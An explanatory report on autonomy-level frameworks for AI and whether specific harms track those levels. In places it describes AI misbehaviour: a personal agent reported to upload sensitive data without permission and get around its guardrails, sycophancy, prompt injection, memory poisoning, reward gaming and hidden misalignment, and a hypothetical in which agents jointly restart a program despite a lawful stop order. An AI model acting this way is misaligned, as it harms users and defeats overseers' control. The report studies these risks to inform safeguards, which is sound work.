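# Risk by level of AI autonomy: the harms linked to advisory, collaborative and agentic use, and the evidence for the links

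## The autonomy levels and the harms assigned to them

Levels of autonomy grade how independently a machine acts, from helping on request while a person does the work to working alone. Engineers have used such scales since the 1970s, and in the 2020s researchers wrote new ones for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly for systems that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these researchers also assign harms to the levels. In the best-known scheme, from Google DeepMind, using AI as a consultant introduces the risks of manipulation and over-trust, where people rely on the AI more than its reliability warrants. A fully autonomous agent introduces the risks of concentration of power and misalignment, where the AI pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend.

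If such a mapping from levels to harms held, a company could use its product's autonomy level to identify which harms to guard against. But the harms might depend instead on how capable the model is, what people talk to it about, or how many people use it, in which case safeguards based on autonomy level would be misplaced.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy, capability and agency, which everyday talk about AI treats as the same thing. It defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as clicking a button on a website or running code. Engineers often call the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions the "harness". Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without its user's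 involvement. Capability is how well the agent performs tasks, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. "Intention" here means any impetus to act and doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. An agent's tools limit what it can carry out, so in practice its agency is the range of things it can do.

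Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which gives it low agency. Its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background of an application and performs large volumes of calculations without supervision. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Capability can vary independently of both. Developers can require a highly capable agent to check with its user before every action, or let a less capable one run alone on a simple, well-scoped task.

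The calculator agent is a small problem for any scheme that infers harm from autonomy alone. Nobody supervises it, and the worst it can do by itself is get sums wrong. With access to a browser and a payment card, the same unsupervised agent could do more damage, even though its autonomy would not have changed.

Some companies have built the separation into their procedures. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out a governance framework for AI agents inside a large enterprise. Reviewers assess what an agent can do and use the result as one factor in deciding which autonomy level to allow it.

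### Six levels, from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, since revised) aims mainly to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It first grades systems by capability. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms all humans. Each grade has a narrow version, for one clearly scoped kind of task, and a general version. The paper calls a general Superhuman system artificial superintelligence (ASI). In September 2023 it rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI.

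Autonomy has its own scale, with six levels. The last column carries the mapping; Morris and colleagues head it "Example Risks Introduced".

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example systems | Capability that unlocks it | Example risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil; typing in a text editor; drawing in a paint program | None | None beyond the status quo |
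| 1: AI as a Tool | The human fully controls the task and automates mundane sub-tasks | Search engine; grammar checker; translation app for reading a sign | Competent Narrow AI (likely); Emerging Narrow AI (possible) | De-skilling (e.g. over-reliance); disruption of established industries |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI takes a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Language model that summarizes documents; code-generating model; recommender system that supplies most of a person's entertainment | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI (likely); Competent Narrow AI (possible) | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
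| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Chess training with a chess-playing AI; social entertainment with AI-generated personalities | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI (likely); Emerging AGI (possible) | Anthropomorphization (e.g. parasocial relationships); rapid societal change |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI drives the interaction; the human gives guidance and feedback or performs subtasks | AI for scientific discovery (e.g. protein folding) | Expert AGI (likely); Exceptional Narrow AI (possible) | Societal-scale ennui; mass labor displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
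| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous AI-powered personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | Exceptional AGI or ASI (likely) | Misalignment; concentration of power |

De-skilling means losing a skill, or never gaining it, because a machine does the task instead. Parasocial relationships are one-sided attachments, like those fans form to celebrities. The paper does not define "decline of human exceptionalism", but it presumably means people lose the special standing their abilities used to give them.

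The fourth column links autonomy to capability. A capability "unlocks" an autonomy level when people could possibly or probably deploy AI at that level successfully, but they don't have to. Morris and colleagues give the example that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people will still have reasons to drive by hand: to teach a learner, to hold a licensing exam, for pleasure, or because bad weather has made the sensors unreliable. Designers and users choose the level, and safety is one of their considerations. A general system can unlock a level at a lower grade than a narrow one because its abilities are uneven and may be quite strong in the one task that somebody wants help with. For example, Level 2 is likely with a narrow system at the Expert grade, but with a general system it is already likely at the Emerging grade.

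The risks in the last column are illustrative judgements from a 2023 position paper, which cites no evidence for the individual pairings. According to the caption, the examples are there to show that decisions about human-AI interaction need care. The paper also predicts that the associated risks will change as society adapts.

If the harm assignments are read as guesses, some seem to follow from the example system more than from the level. Parasocial attachment is an obvious worry with "AI-generated personalities" but a strange one with a chess trainer, though both are Level 3 examples. Radicalization and targeted manipulation fit the recommender system at Level 2 much better than the document summarizer. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, explains the manipulation entry by pointing to recommender algorithms, targeted advertisements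 and content moderation. The recommender also fits awkwardly at Level 2, where the AI acts only when somebody invokes it. A protein-folding model, the example for Level 4, predicts a structure when a scientist supplies a sequence, which looks more like consulting than driving the interaction.

Morris and colleagues also assign harms to capability levels. They link economic disruption and job displacement to Expert AGI, and they link Exceptional AGI and ASI to the danger that a system deceives its operators to reach a wrongly specified goal. In the autonomy table, mass labor displacement appears at Level 4, which Expert AGI is likely to unlock, and misalignment appears at Level 5, which requires Exceptional AGI. Because autonomy and capability rise together, readers can't tell from the table whether people lose their jobs because AI drives the work or because AI has become good enough to do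 it. Morris and colleagues also expect plain mistakes in carrying out tasks to be less of a risk with Expert AGI than with weaker systems, so higher capability can also reduce harm.

### Two strains at Level 5

Morris and colleagues write that their definition of Level 5 implicitly assumes an AI that "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and can identify when to consult people. Yet the first risk they list for Level 5 is misalignment. If the definition is read strictly, a misaligned system would not be at Level 5, so no evidence could connect Level 5 with misalignment.

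The table also lists autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", but they are now on the market. Meta, the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp, released one named Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to the company's description, quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), Muse takes a goal from its user, helps to draw up a plan and then "advances the work on its own"; it can fill out forms and negotiate. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) reports that Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an emulated computer in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user is away. Paul also saw internal posts by Meta employees who were testing it. One called Muse "the third participant" on a honeymoon because it had arranged the travel so well. Another had asked it to watch for tickets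 that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. Others described an agent that uploaded sensitive information without permission, and one that got around its guardrails and exposed personal photos. Three weeks after Muse's release, OpenAI presented its own personal agents, "dots", which CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes as helpers for scheduling, travel, budgeting and writing software.

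Whether any of this is Level 5 depends on what the level requires. Lassiter and Bent still wrote in 2026 that fully autonomous agents are not in operation, and the employees' posts support them if Level 5 requires an AI that behaves well without supervision. But if the level describes only the role that people give a system, Muse is at or near the top, whether or not it is ready for that role. The second reading is better for thinking about harm because it removes the contradiction. A company can make an AI an autonomous agent before it behaves well enough for the role, and misalignment is then a risk of doing so.

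Autonomy levels therefore apply to uses of a product rather than to the product itself. Users of ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent for office tasks, decide what it can access, when it reports back and which steps need their approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Two colleagues with different settings may be using the same software at different levels.

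### Levels named for the user

Feng and colleagues build their scale around that choice. They vary only the user's role and keep the model, the tools, the computer and the request the same. In every case, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand, e.g. suggests search queries, summarizes a report, completes code | Plans and controls the whole workflow |
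| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks in parallel | Edits the plan, divides the work, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work over long periods; asks for expertise and preferences | Answers, comments and requests changes, but may have no way to take direct control |
| 4 | Approver | Makes contact only when it hits an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off | Approves or rejects, supplies credentials |
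| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles by itself | Reads the activity log; can press an emergency off-switch |

The two scales use the term "consultant" and the level numbers differently. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that waits for somebody to ask it, while Feng and colleagues use it for a human whom the AI asks. Collaboration is Level 3 on Morris and colleagues' older scale and Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' newer one. Feng and colleagues also define Level 5 more strictly, since the agent "comes with no means for" user involvement beyond the off-switch. Muse does not meet that definition because its user can send it messages and revoke its access to an app. Level numbers below refer to Morris and colleagues' scale unless Feng and colleagues are named.

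Assigning an agent to a level is harder than defining the levels. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an evaluator first runs the agent on a benchmark without help. If the agent reaches a set success rate, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a helper joins in, at first only to approve or reject, then to give advice, and so on down the scale. The least involvement the agent needs to reach the threshold determines its level. The result partly reflects design, because an agent that waits for approval will stall when nobody gives it. But it also depends on capability, since a clumsy agent that never asks for anything will fail the unassisted round and receive a lower level, even though its autonomy is high by Feng and colleagues' own definition.

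*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rates 30 widely used agents on Feng and colleagues' scale, based on public documents and correspondence with developers as of December 31, 2025. The Index's website lists chat agents at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate a web browser for the user, at Levels 4 and 5. Enterprise agents are at Levels 1 and 2 while a business is designing them and at Levels 3 to 5 once deployed. The researchers did not test how the agents behave, so the ratings reflect design and marketing more than behavior.

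Both scales descend from the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level, as worded in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), the human "does everything manually". Psychologists have since run experiments on people who supervise machines at various levels of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from the ten-level scale through later human-factors research and the levels of driving automation to Morris and colleagues. Morris and colleagues say the older scales describe how much control a designer gives the computer, while theirs describes a style of interaction between a person and an AI. Not everyone accepts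 that one scale is enough. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), for example, counts at least five dimensions of autonomy and largely avoids a single number.

### Advisory, collaborative and agentic use

Most evidence about harm is not detailed enough to sort into six levels. A study of people who take advice from a chatbot, or a report about an agent that deleted files, rarely has enough detail to separate Level 1 from Level 2 or Level 4 from Level 5. This report therefore simplifies the levels into three broader groups, which are easier to apply. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues propose these groups.

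In advisory use (Levels 1 and 2), the AI informs, suggests or drafts on request, and a person decides and acts. In collaborative use (Level 3), the person and the AI share the work and adjust the goals together. In agentic use (Levels 4 and 5), the AI leads or carries out the work, while a person guides it, approves its steps or only watches. On Feng and colleagues' scale, advisory use corresponds roughly to Level 1, collaborative use to Level 2 and agentic use to Levels 3 to 5. Supervision varies widely within agentic use. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" if the system needs approval for each action, "on the loop" if the system acts unless the human steps in, and "out of the loop" if no human is involved.

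Advisory and agentic use lead to harm in different ways. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for example by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, while an agent can do the damage directly, for instance by hacking a website. In advisory use, a person has to act on the system's mistake before it causes harm, and how much protection that gives depends on how carefully people check what they are told.

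### Three things the mapping could mean

Morris and colleagues put de-skilling at Level 1, while Feng and colleagues name it among the slow harms of autonomous AI, at the other end of the scale. Whether they disagree depends on what assigning a harm to a level means, and it could mean at least three things. In what follows, H(L) stands for how often, or how badly, a given harm occurs per use at level L, with the model, task and kind of user kept the same across levels.

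- **Onset:** the harm first appears at level k. H(L) is zero, or close to it, for every L below k, and clearly above zero at k.
- **Peak:** the harm is worst at level k. H(k) is greater than H(L) at every other level.
- **Gradient:** the harm grows with each level. H(L + 1) is greater than H(L) all the way up.

The two groups of authors agree if de-skilling begins at Level 1, when people start to use a grammar checker, and gets steadily worse as machines take over more of the writing, but not if it peaks at Level 1.

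The word "introduced" in the table suggests onset, as does Morris and colleagues' remark that new styles of interaction bring "new classes of risk". One well-documented case of the harm at a lower level seriously weakens an onset claim, and a steady supply of such cases refutes it. For example, if a chatbot with no tools flatters its users at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy), and its developer never wanted this, that is misalignment in advisory use, three levels below where the table introduces it. An onset claim is much harder to confirm than to refute, since a lack of reports from the lower levels means little unless somebody has looked for the harm there.

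Showing that a harm peaks at one level of autonomy requires measuring it at lower and higher levels too. An experiment in which people over-trust an AI adviser does not by itself establish that over-trust peaks at Level 2. Researchers also have to measure over-trust in a search engine and in an agent, preferably with the same people and the same task. The comparison has to use rates, because if far more people ask chatbots for advice than delegate tasks to agents, advisory use can produce more incident reports even if each use is safer. For the two harms assigned to Level 5, a peak is hard to distinguish from a steady increase with autonomy, because there is no higher level at which the harm could fall.

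Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise. They qualify this claim in their detailed analysis. They write that some risks are inherent in the underlying model and present at every level, some grow as autonomy magnifies an existing weakness, and for some values autonomy brings benefits along with the risks. Inaccuracy fits both of the first two descriptions, since it is present from the lowest level and grows with autonomy. The model makes mistakes at any level, but a mistake that would only have been a wrong answer becomes a wrong choice of tool in an agent, and the errors compound over many steps.

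To test whether harm rises with autonomy, a researcher would run one model at several levels of autonomy and measure the harm at each. Feng and colleagues' running example suits such an experiment because only the user's role changes. If the harm stays the same across levels but rises when a stronger model is used at the same level, the increase is due to capability. Some steps between levels may make little difference to the harm. Feng and colleagues judge the risks to be similar for an agent that can earn money entirely by itself and one that needs a simple approval from its user to do the same.

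Experiments of this kind suit harms to individual users, but six of the twelve harms in the table concern whole economies or societies: disruption of industries, rapid societal change, ennui, labor displacement, the decline of human exceptionalism and concentration of power. Researchers cannot assign one country to Level 2 and another to Level 4, so they have to compare occupations and years, over a period in which models simultaneously became more capable, more autonomous and more widely used. For harms that have not happened yet, they have only arguments and scenarios.

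## Arguments that risk depends on autonomy, and objections to a single scale

Agents can do harm directly, while a chatbot's answers do harm only if somebody acts on them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilizational catastrophe, a system that chooses its own intermediate steps and takes them without needing approval for each one also has more opportunities to turn one instruction into a series of consequential actions. Arguments that risk rises with autonomy mostly build on this difference, and they hold even if the AI has no bad aims.

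### Checks, permissions and reversibility

The usual argument that risk depends on autonomy starts from how often humans check an agent's work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "low autonomy" for agents that pause for approval at frequent checkpoints, so more autonomy means more actions between checks. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 of a 20-step task, a check after every step limits the loss to that step, but with a check only at the end, 17 further steps may rest on the misreading.

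An agent that has to finish a job alone needs access to whatever the job involves, so people who grant more autonomy tend to grant more access too. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cybersecurity agencies say that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. They describe a hypothetical company that puts an agent in charge of procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

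Finally, according to *Separating Capability from Permission*, errors become harder to undo and failures harder to contain as an organization moves up the paper's autonomy levels. The paper illustrates reversibility with two agents. One commits changes to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions of the code, so a team can restore them. The other generates and executes control commands for an industrial chemical process, whose reactions nobody can undo.

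But those two agents differ in what they control, and could have exactly the same autonomy. More autonomy means fewer checks by definition. Wider permissions and less reversible actions often come with it, but only because of how companies deploy agents, and a company can choose otherwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also concedes that access restrictions, task boundaries and mechanisms that interrupt bad behavior change how autonomy affects safety.

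### How errors accumulate

Simple arithmetic shows why removing checks could matter so much. Let *p* be the chance that an agent makes an error at any one step, *c* the share of errors that a reviewer catches and corrects before the agent moves on, and *n* the number of steps. The chance that at least one error gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

The figures in this table are invented. They assume a 1% chance of error at each step.

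| Length of task | No review | Review catches 30% of errors | Review catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 18% | 13% | 4% |
| 100 steps | 63% | 50% | 18% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step still leaves an error in nearly a fifth of its 20-step tasks. Good review cuts that to about one task in 25, but poor review barely reduces it. How well people review the work of machines determines which column is closer to reality, and psychologists have studied this for decades.

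The formula assumes that steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. But real errors often share a cause. If the agent misunderstands the request, it may get every step wrong. If all errors came from such misunderstandings, a 1% error rate per step would mean that 1% of tasks go wrong at every step, rather than that 18% of tasks have at least one error. An early error can also cause later ones, which leaves the 18% unchanged but makes the affected tasks worse. The formula also treats the reviewer's catches as independent, but a reviewer who doesn't understand a certain kind of error will miss it every time.

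In this calculation, autonomy lowers *c*, since nobody is reviewing, and allows a larger *n*. Capability affects *p*. A better model with an error rate of 0.2% per step and no review would let an error through in 4% of 20-step tasks, the same share as the weaker model with good review. This is one reason it's hard to separate the effects of autonomy and capability using results alone. Better models don't necessarily reduce the share of tasks with an uncaught error, because people may give them longer tasks. At 0.2% per step, the share for 100-step tasks is back at 18%.

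The formula also leaves out how much harm an error can do, so twenty database searches get the same score as twenty bank transfers. An agent can also correct some of its own mistakes, for example by testing code it has written, which lowers the risk without more human involvement.

### Which risks rise, value by value

Mitchell and colleagues make the most detailed version of the argument. They collected statements about AI agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values. They then judged what happens for each value as autonomy increases.

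| Their judgement | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk grows with autonomy | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Risk comes from the underlying model at every level, and autonomy adds to it | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Autonomy brings both benefits and risks | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Risk comes from the underlying model at every level, and autonomy brings both benefits and risks | Equity, sustainability |

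Flexibility, meaning the ability to work with many tools and systems, is a selling point, but an agent that can use a bank account to buy things can also drain it. On safety, Mitchell and colleagues worry that actions that look harmless individually may combine to cause harm. They also point out that an agent using the same screens and buttons as a person can delete files or impersonate its user without setting off any warning system. Agents reduce privacy because they need to know where their users are going and whom they are meeting, and they often have access to calendars and contacts.

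They accept that autonomy has benefits. A more autonomous system can assist with more because it needs less guidance. An accurate system saves more time as it takes on more kinds of task, although tracing an error through a long chain of steps can use up the time saved. Their example of a benefit to equity is a meeting assistant that displays how long each person has spoken. But the risk that someone loses their job increases as a system comes closer to being an artificial worker.

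Some of the judgements are better supported than others. Mitchell and colleagues mark the risks of humanlikeness as growing with autonomy, but they give no reason why. Their explanation is that even the simplest systems can be uncannily humanlike and that all levels carry the benefits and risks, and they leave humanlikeness out of the list of rising risks in their closing summary. If the explanation is right and the mark is wrong, then anthropomorphization, which Morris and colleagues introduce at Level 3, comes with the language model and doesn't depend on autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues also give only the direction of each change, not its size, so a company can't use their analysis to work out whether one more level of autonomy doubles a risk or raises it by 1%.

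Mitchell and colleagues argue against full autonomy because developers would lose control of the code. At the lower levels of their five-level scale, developers write the functions and the model decides when and how to use them. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code. As long as developers control the code, they can prevent dangerous actions, for example by blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can act in ways that nobody foresaw, and perhaps override human control altogether. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

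Since they also find that several benefits rise with autonomy, their conclusion follows only if semi-autonomous systems can deliver most of those benefits, and they don't try to measure that. Their historical evidence is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The incident strongly supports human checks on nuclear weapons, but it is weak evidence against letting an agent write a script to rename some files. Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy covers systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents that write and run programs are now ordinary products, and whether they meet this definition depends on what counts as a constraint. An agent that can run any code inside a sealed-off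 computer is still constrained, and this may protect people better than a lower autonomy level would.

### More risk or different risk

Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* that autonomy not only makes existing risks bigger but also changes their structure, so developers can't protect agents just by applying chatbot safeguards more strictly. They adapt Morris and colleagues' levels and describe each new level as a "qualitative shift" that brings its own threats.

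Su and colleagues' Level 1 covers systems such as FAQ bots, which follow fixed scripts and pose a low security risk. Level 2 systems, such as voice assistants, have some memory and planning, which brings a risk of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. Level 3 systems plan and act in a loop. An attacker can poison their memory, so that a false entry from one task distorts later ones. These systems may also misuse tools or become unstable over long tasks. Level 4 systems revise their own strategies, which can reinforce their errors or teach them to score well on a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. At Level 5, Su and colleagues fear pseudo-alignment, where cooperative behavior hides other aims.

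In practice, filtering what goes into the model seems unlikely to help much if the problem is a memory it stored last week, or a sequence of tool calls that are each allowed. But these openings come from the memory and the tools rather than autonomy. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can have its memory poisoned, even if it acts only when somebody asks it something. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent runs unsupervised all day and has little or no long-term memory. Su and colleagues' levels combine autonomy with a list of components, and most of the new threats come from the components. Su and colleagues also define Level 5 agents as "value-aligned" while naming hidden misalignment as the main threat at that level, which repeats the contradiction in Morris and colleagues' Level 5.

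The six cybersecurity agencies take a position between the two views. They write that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models. An agent that monitors an inbox might download malware because an attacker put malicious instructions in a phishing email. A chatbot that summarizes the same email has the same weakness, but it can only produce a bad summary. The agencies also describe problems that a single chatbot doesn't have. In one of their scenarios, agents keep handing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce made-up outputs, which other agents accept as true. The number of connected agents causes this failure as much as the autonomy of any one of them.

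### Is an AI that only advises safe?

If AI is dangerous because it acts, one remedy is to build AI that never acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group that worried about superintelligent agents. In Karnofsky's description, a "tool" and an "agent" both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then executes the action, while the tool shows a person the action, its probable results and other actions that would do well. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it plans routes better than its users can but leaves the driving to them.

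One reply is that an adviser can do harm through the people it advises. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers an AI that only answers questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who talk to it. Drivers can check a route by driving it, but people who ask for a new drug or an economic policy will find the answer much harder to check, and may have to rely on the system's own summary of the consequences. If developers train the system to give answers that people approve of, they will unintentionally reward persuasive answers as well as true ones.

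Advice can also turn into decisions without any manipulation. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, describe credit-scoring algorithms that banks introduced as decision support. Human reviewers increasingly deferred to the scores, until the algorithms were in effect making the decisions. They report a milder version in medicine, where diagnostic systems introduced as advisory sometimes influence doctors more than anyone planned. The formal autonomy level of such a system never changes, because a person still approves every decision.

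Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that even if tools are safe, they won't last. An AI that has to wait for a person to approve each action is slower and costs more to use, so companies with agents will outcompete companies with tools. Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because the methods that let a system choose actions in the world also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. A developer who rules out all such choices to keep the system a tool makes it less useful.

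The economic half of this prediction has held up fairly well. Muse and ChatGPT Work come from companies that started their AI business with chatbots or used them as a stepping stone. But Gwern's argument shows only that competition may lead people to move beyond advisory AI, not that advisory AI is dangerous. The same pressure features in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence by handing over one decision after another. Laws or agreements between companies could in principle counter it.

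Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues revived the idea of non-agentic AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the available data with an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would estimate their own uncertainty. The system would be trained to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people, because Bengio and colleagues see those two goals as a source of deception. If others build agents anyway, Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that software can block the action if the probability is too high.

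Karnofsky's tool lacks the step that executes the action, but it still searches for whatever increases a chosen quantity, whereas Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to have no goal of its own to pursue in the world. This difference matters for the mapping because an autonomy level depends only on whether a system acts and who approves it. A flattering chatbot and an honest one are therefore at the same level. Conversely, a developer could write a short program that repeatedly prompts an honest question-answering system for the next action and carries out every answer automatically. That would move the system from advisory to agentic without changing the model.

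### Objections to a single scale

Critics also object, more basically, that autonomy scales combine several different things in one measure. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that automation and human control are separate dimensions. On the older scales, human control falls as automation rises. A digital camera is a counterexample because it sets focus, aperture and shutter speed automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can see the result at once. Shneiderman recommends designing systems with both high automation and high human control.

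This objection applies more strongly to scales of automation than to Feng and colleagues' scale, which grades the user's involvement. On that scale the camera has low autonomy because it does nothing until somebody presses the button. But Shneiderman's point still applies in part to agents, because two agents that ask their users equally few questions can differ greatly in how easily users can preview, stop or undo the agent's actions. A scale that counts only the questions doesn't measure that difference.

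Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already moved away from a single number in 2000, when they applied their levels of automation separately to four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be fully automatic in the first two and leave the rest to a person. Karnofsky's tool works roughly this way, except that it also recommends an action.

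Engin and Hand propose three dimensions: decision authority (who ultimately decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention) and accountability (who answers for the outcome). In their example, an algorithm that looks for fraudulent payments runs without supervision and either flags suspicious cases for a person to review or declines the payments itself. Process autonomy is equally high in both versions, but the version that declines payments has more decision authority and needs stronger safeguards. They also stress that a system's position on these dimensions can drift, as it did with the credit scores, and that risk depends on the application, since the same language model can be used to summarize articles or to support clinical decisions.

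Engin and Hand want regulators to keep using categories, but to track the underlying dimensions and redraw the categories based on them. Doctors do something similar when they measure height and weight, which vary continuously, and use cut-offs on the body mass index to decide whom to treat. Engin and Hand acknowledge that rules that change too often leave companies unsure what applies to them.

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk divide autonomy into five dimensions: how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its environment is, how much authority people have delegated to it, and whether it can create further agents. They argue that risk arises from combinations of these. In their worked example, a government has lawfully ordered a dangerous program to stop in a data center with five agents. No single agent can defeat the order, but two of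 them can restart the program together while each follows its own rules. The scheduling agent is allowed to classify the program as critical and create a standby copy, which the order doesn't cover, and another agent is allowed to restart critical programs that have a copy. Of the 31 possible groupings of the five agents, 10 can defeat the order.

All five agents are at the same autonomy level on Sahoo and Shenk's scale, so it must be their permissions, rather than the level, that make some groups dangerous and others not. Sahoo and Shenk also show that one agent with all of a group's permissions could do exactly what the group can do. They derived these results by hand from a small model they designed, without an experiment, and the model doesn't show how often real agents would behave this way. It shows that a reviewer who checks agents one at a time, from the ordinary starting state, would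 approve all five and miss the dangerous groups.

Autonomy is also difficult to measure. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a correlation between autonomy measured this way and harm might be a correlation between capability and harm. Still, people who must approve or refuse an agent need something shorter than a five-dimensional description. Sahoo and Shenk themselves use a scale from A0 (recommendations only) to A4 (able to change how other agents receive authority) for their scenarios.

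### How guidance and company schemes use autonomy

Official guidance mostly accepts that risk rises with autonomy but avoids quantifying it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organizations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, because the potential impact of a malfunction grows with it. They should then choose whether people are in, on or out of the loop, depending on how bad the consequences could be. The advice suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

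The NCSC offers graded scales for access rather than autonomy. One has four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally run model. Another grades how well the organization isolates the agent's computer from other work. In effect, the NCSC treats autonomy as a reason to control access. It also says that the evidence base is still developing, and *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will replace the advice. Until then, organizations should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they are prepared to accept.

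The six-agency guidance from May 2026, which the NCSC co-wrote, is stricter and recommends agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the guidance's conclusion that organizations should prioritize "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and evaluation methods mature.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has not yet tied safeguards to levels of autonomy. Inria (2026), the French computer science institute, quotes the OECD's February 2026 definition of AI agents as systems that act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", which does not specify how many degrees there are. The OECD mentions a typology for policymakers as possible future work, but autonomy would be only one of its criteria, alongside adaptiveness, domain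 of operation and scale of impact.

Companies need something more definite because they must approve or reject each agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* treats the autonomy level as a statement of how much accountability an organization is willing to take on. At level A1, an error affects a single use, and the person who started the action corrects it directly. At A4, people rely on goals and limits set in advance instead of supervising execution, even where the agent's actions may be irreversible.

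The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* goes furthest in turning such judgements into numbers. It maps Feng and colleagues' Levels 1 and 2 to low risk, Levels 3 and 4 to medium and Level 5 to high. Reviewers also score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius", or how many people a failure could affect. A 3 on any dimension or Level 5 autonomy alone puts the agent in the high-risk tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana, who developed the framework, chose this rule so that averaging the scores wouldn't hide a serious danger.

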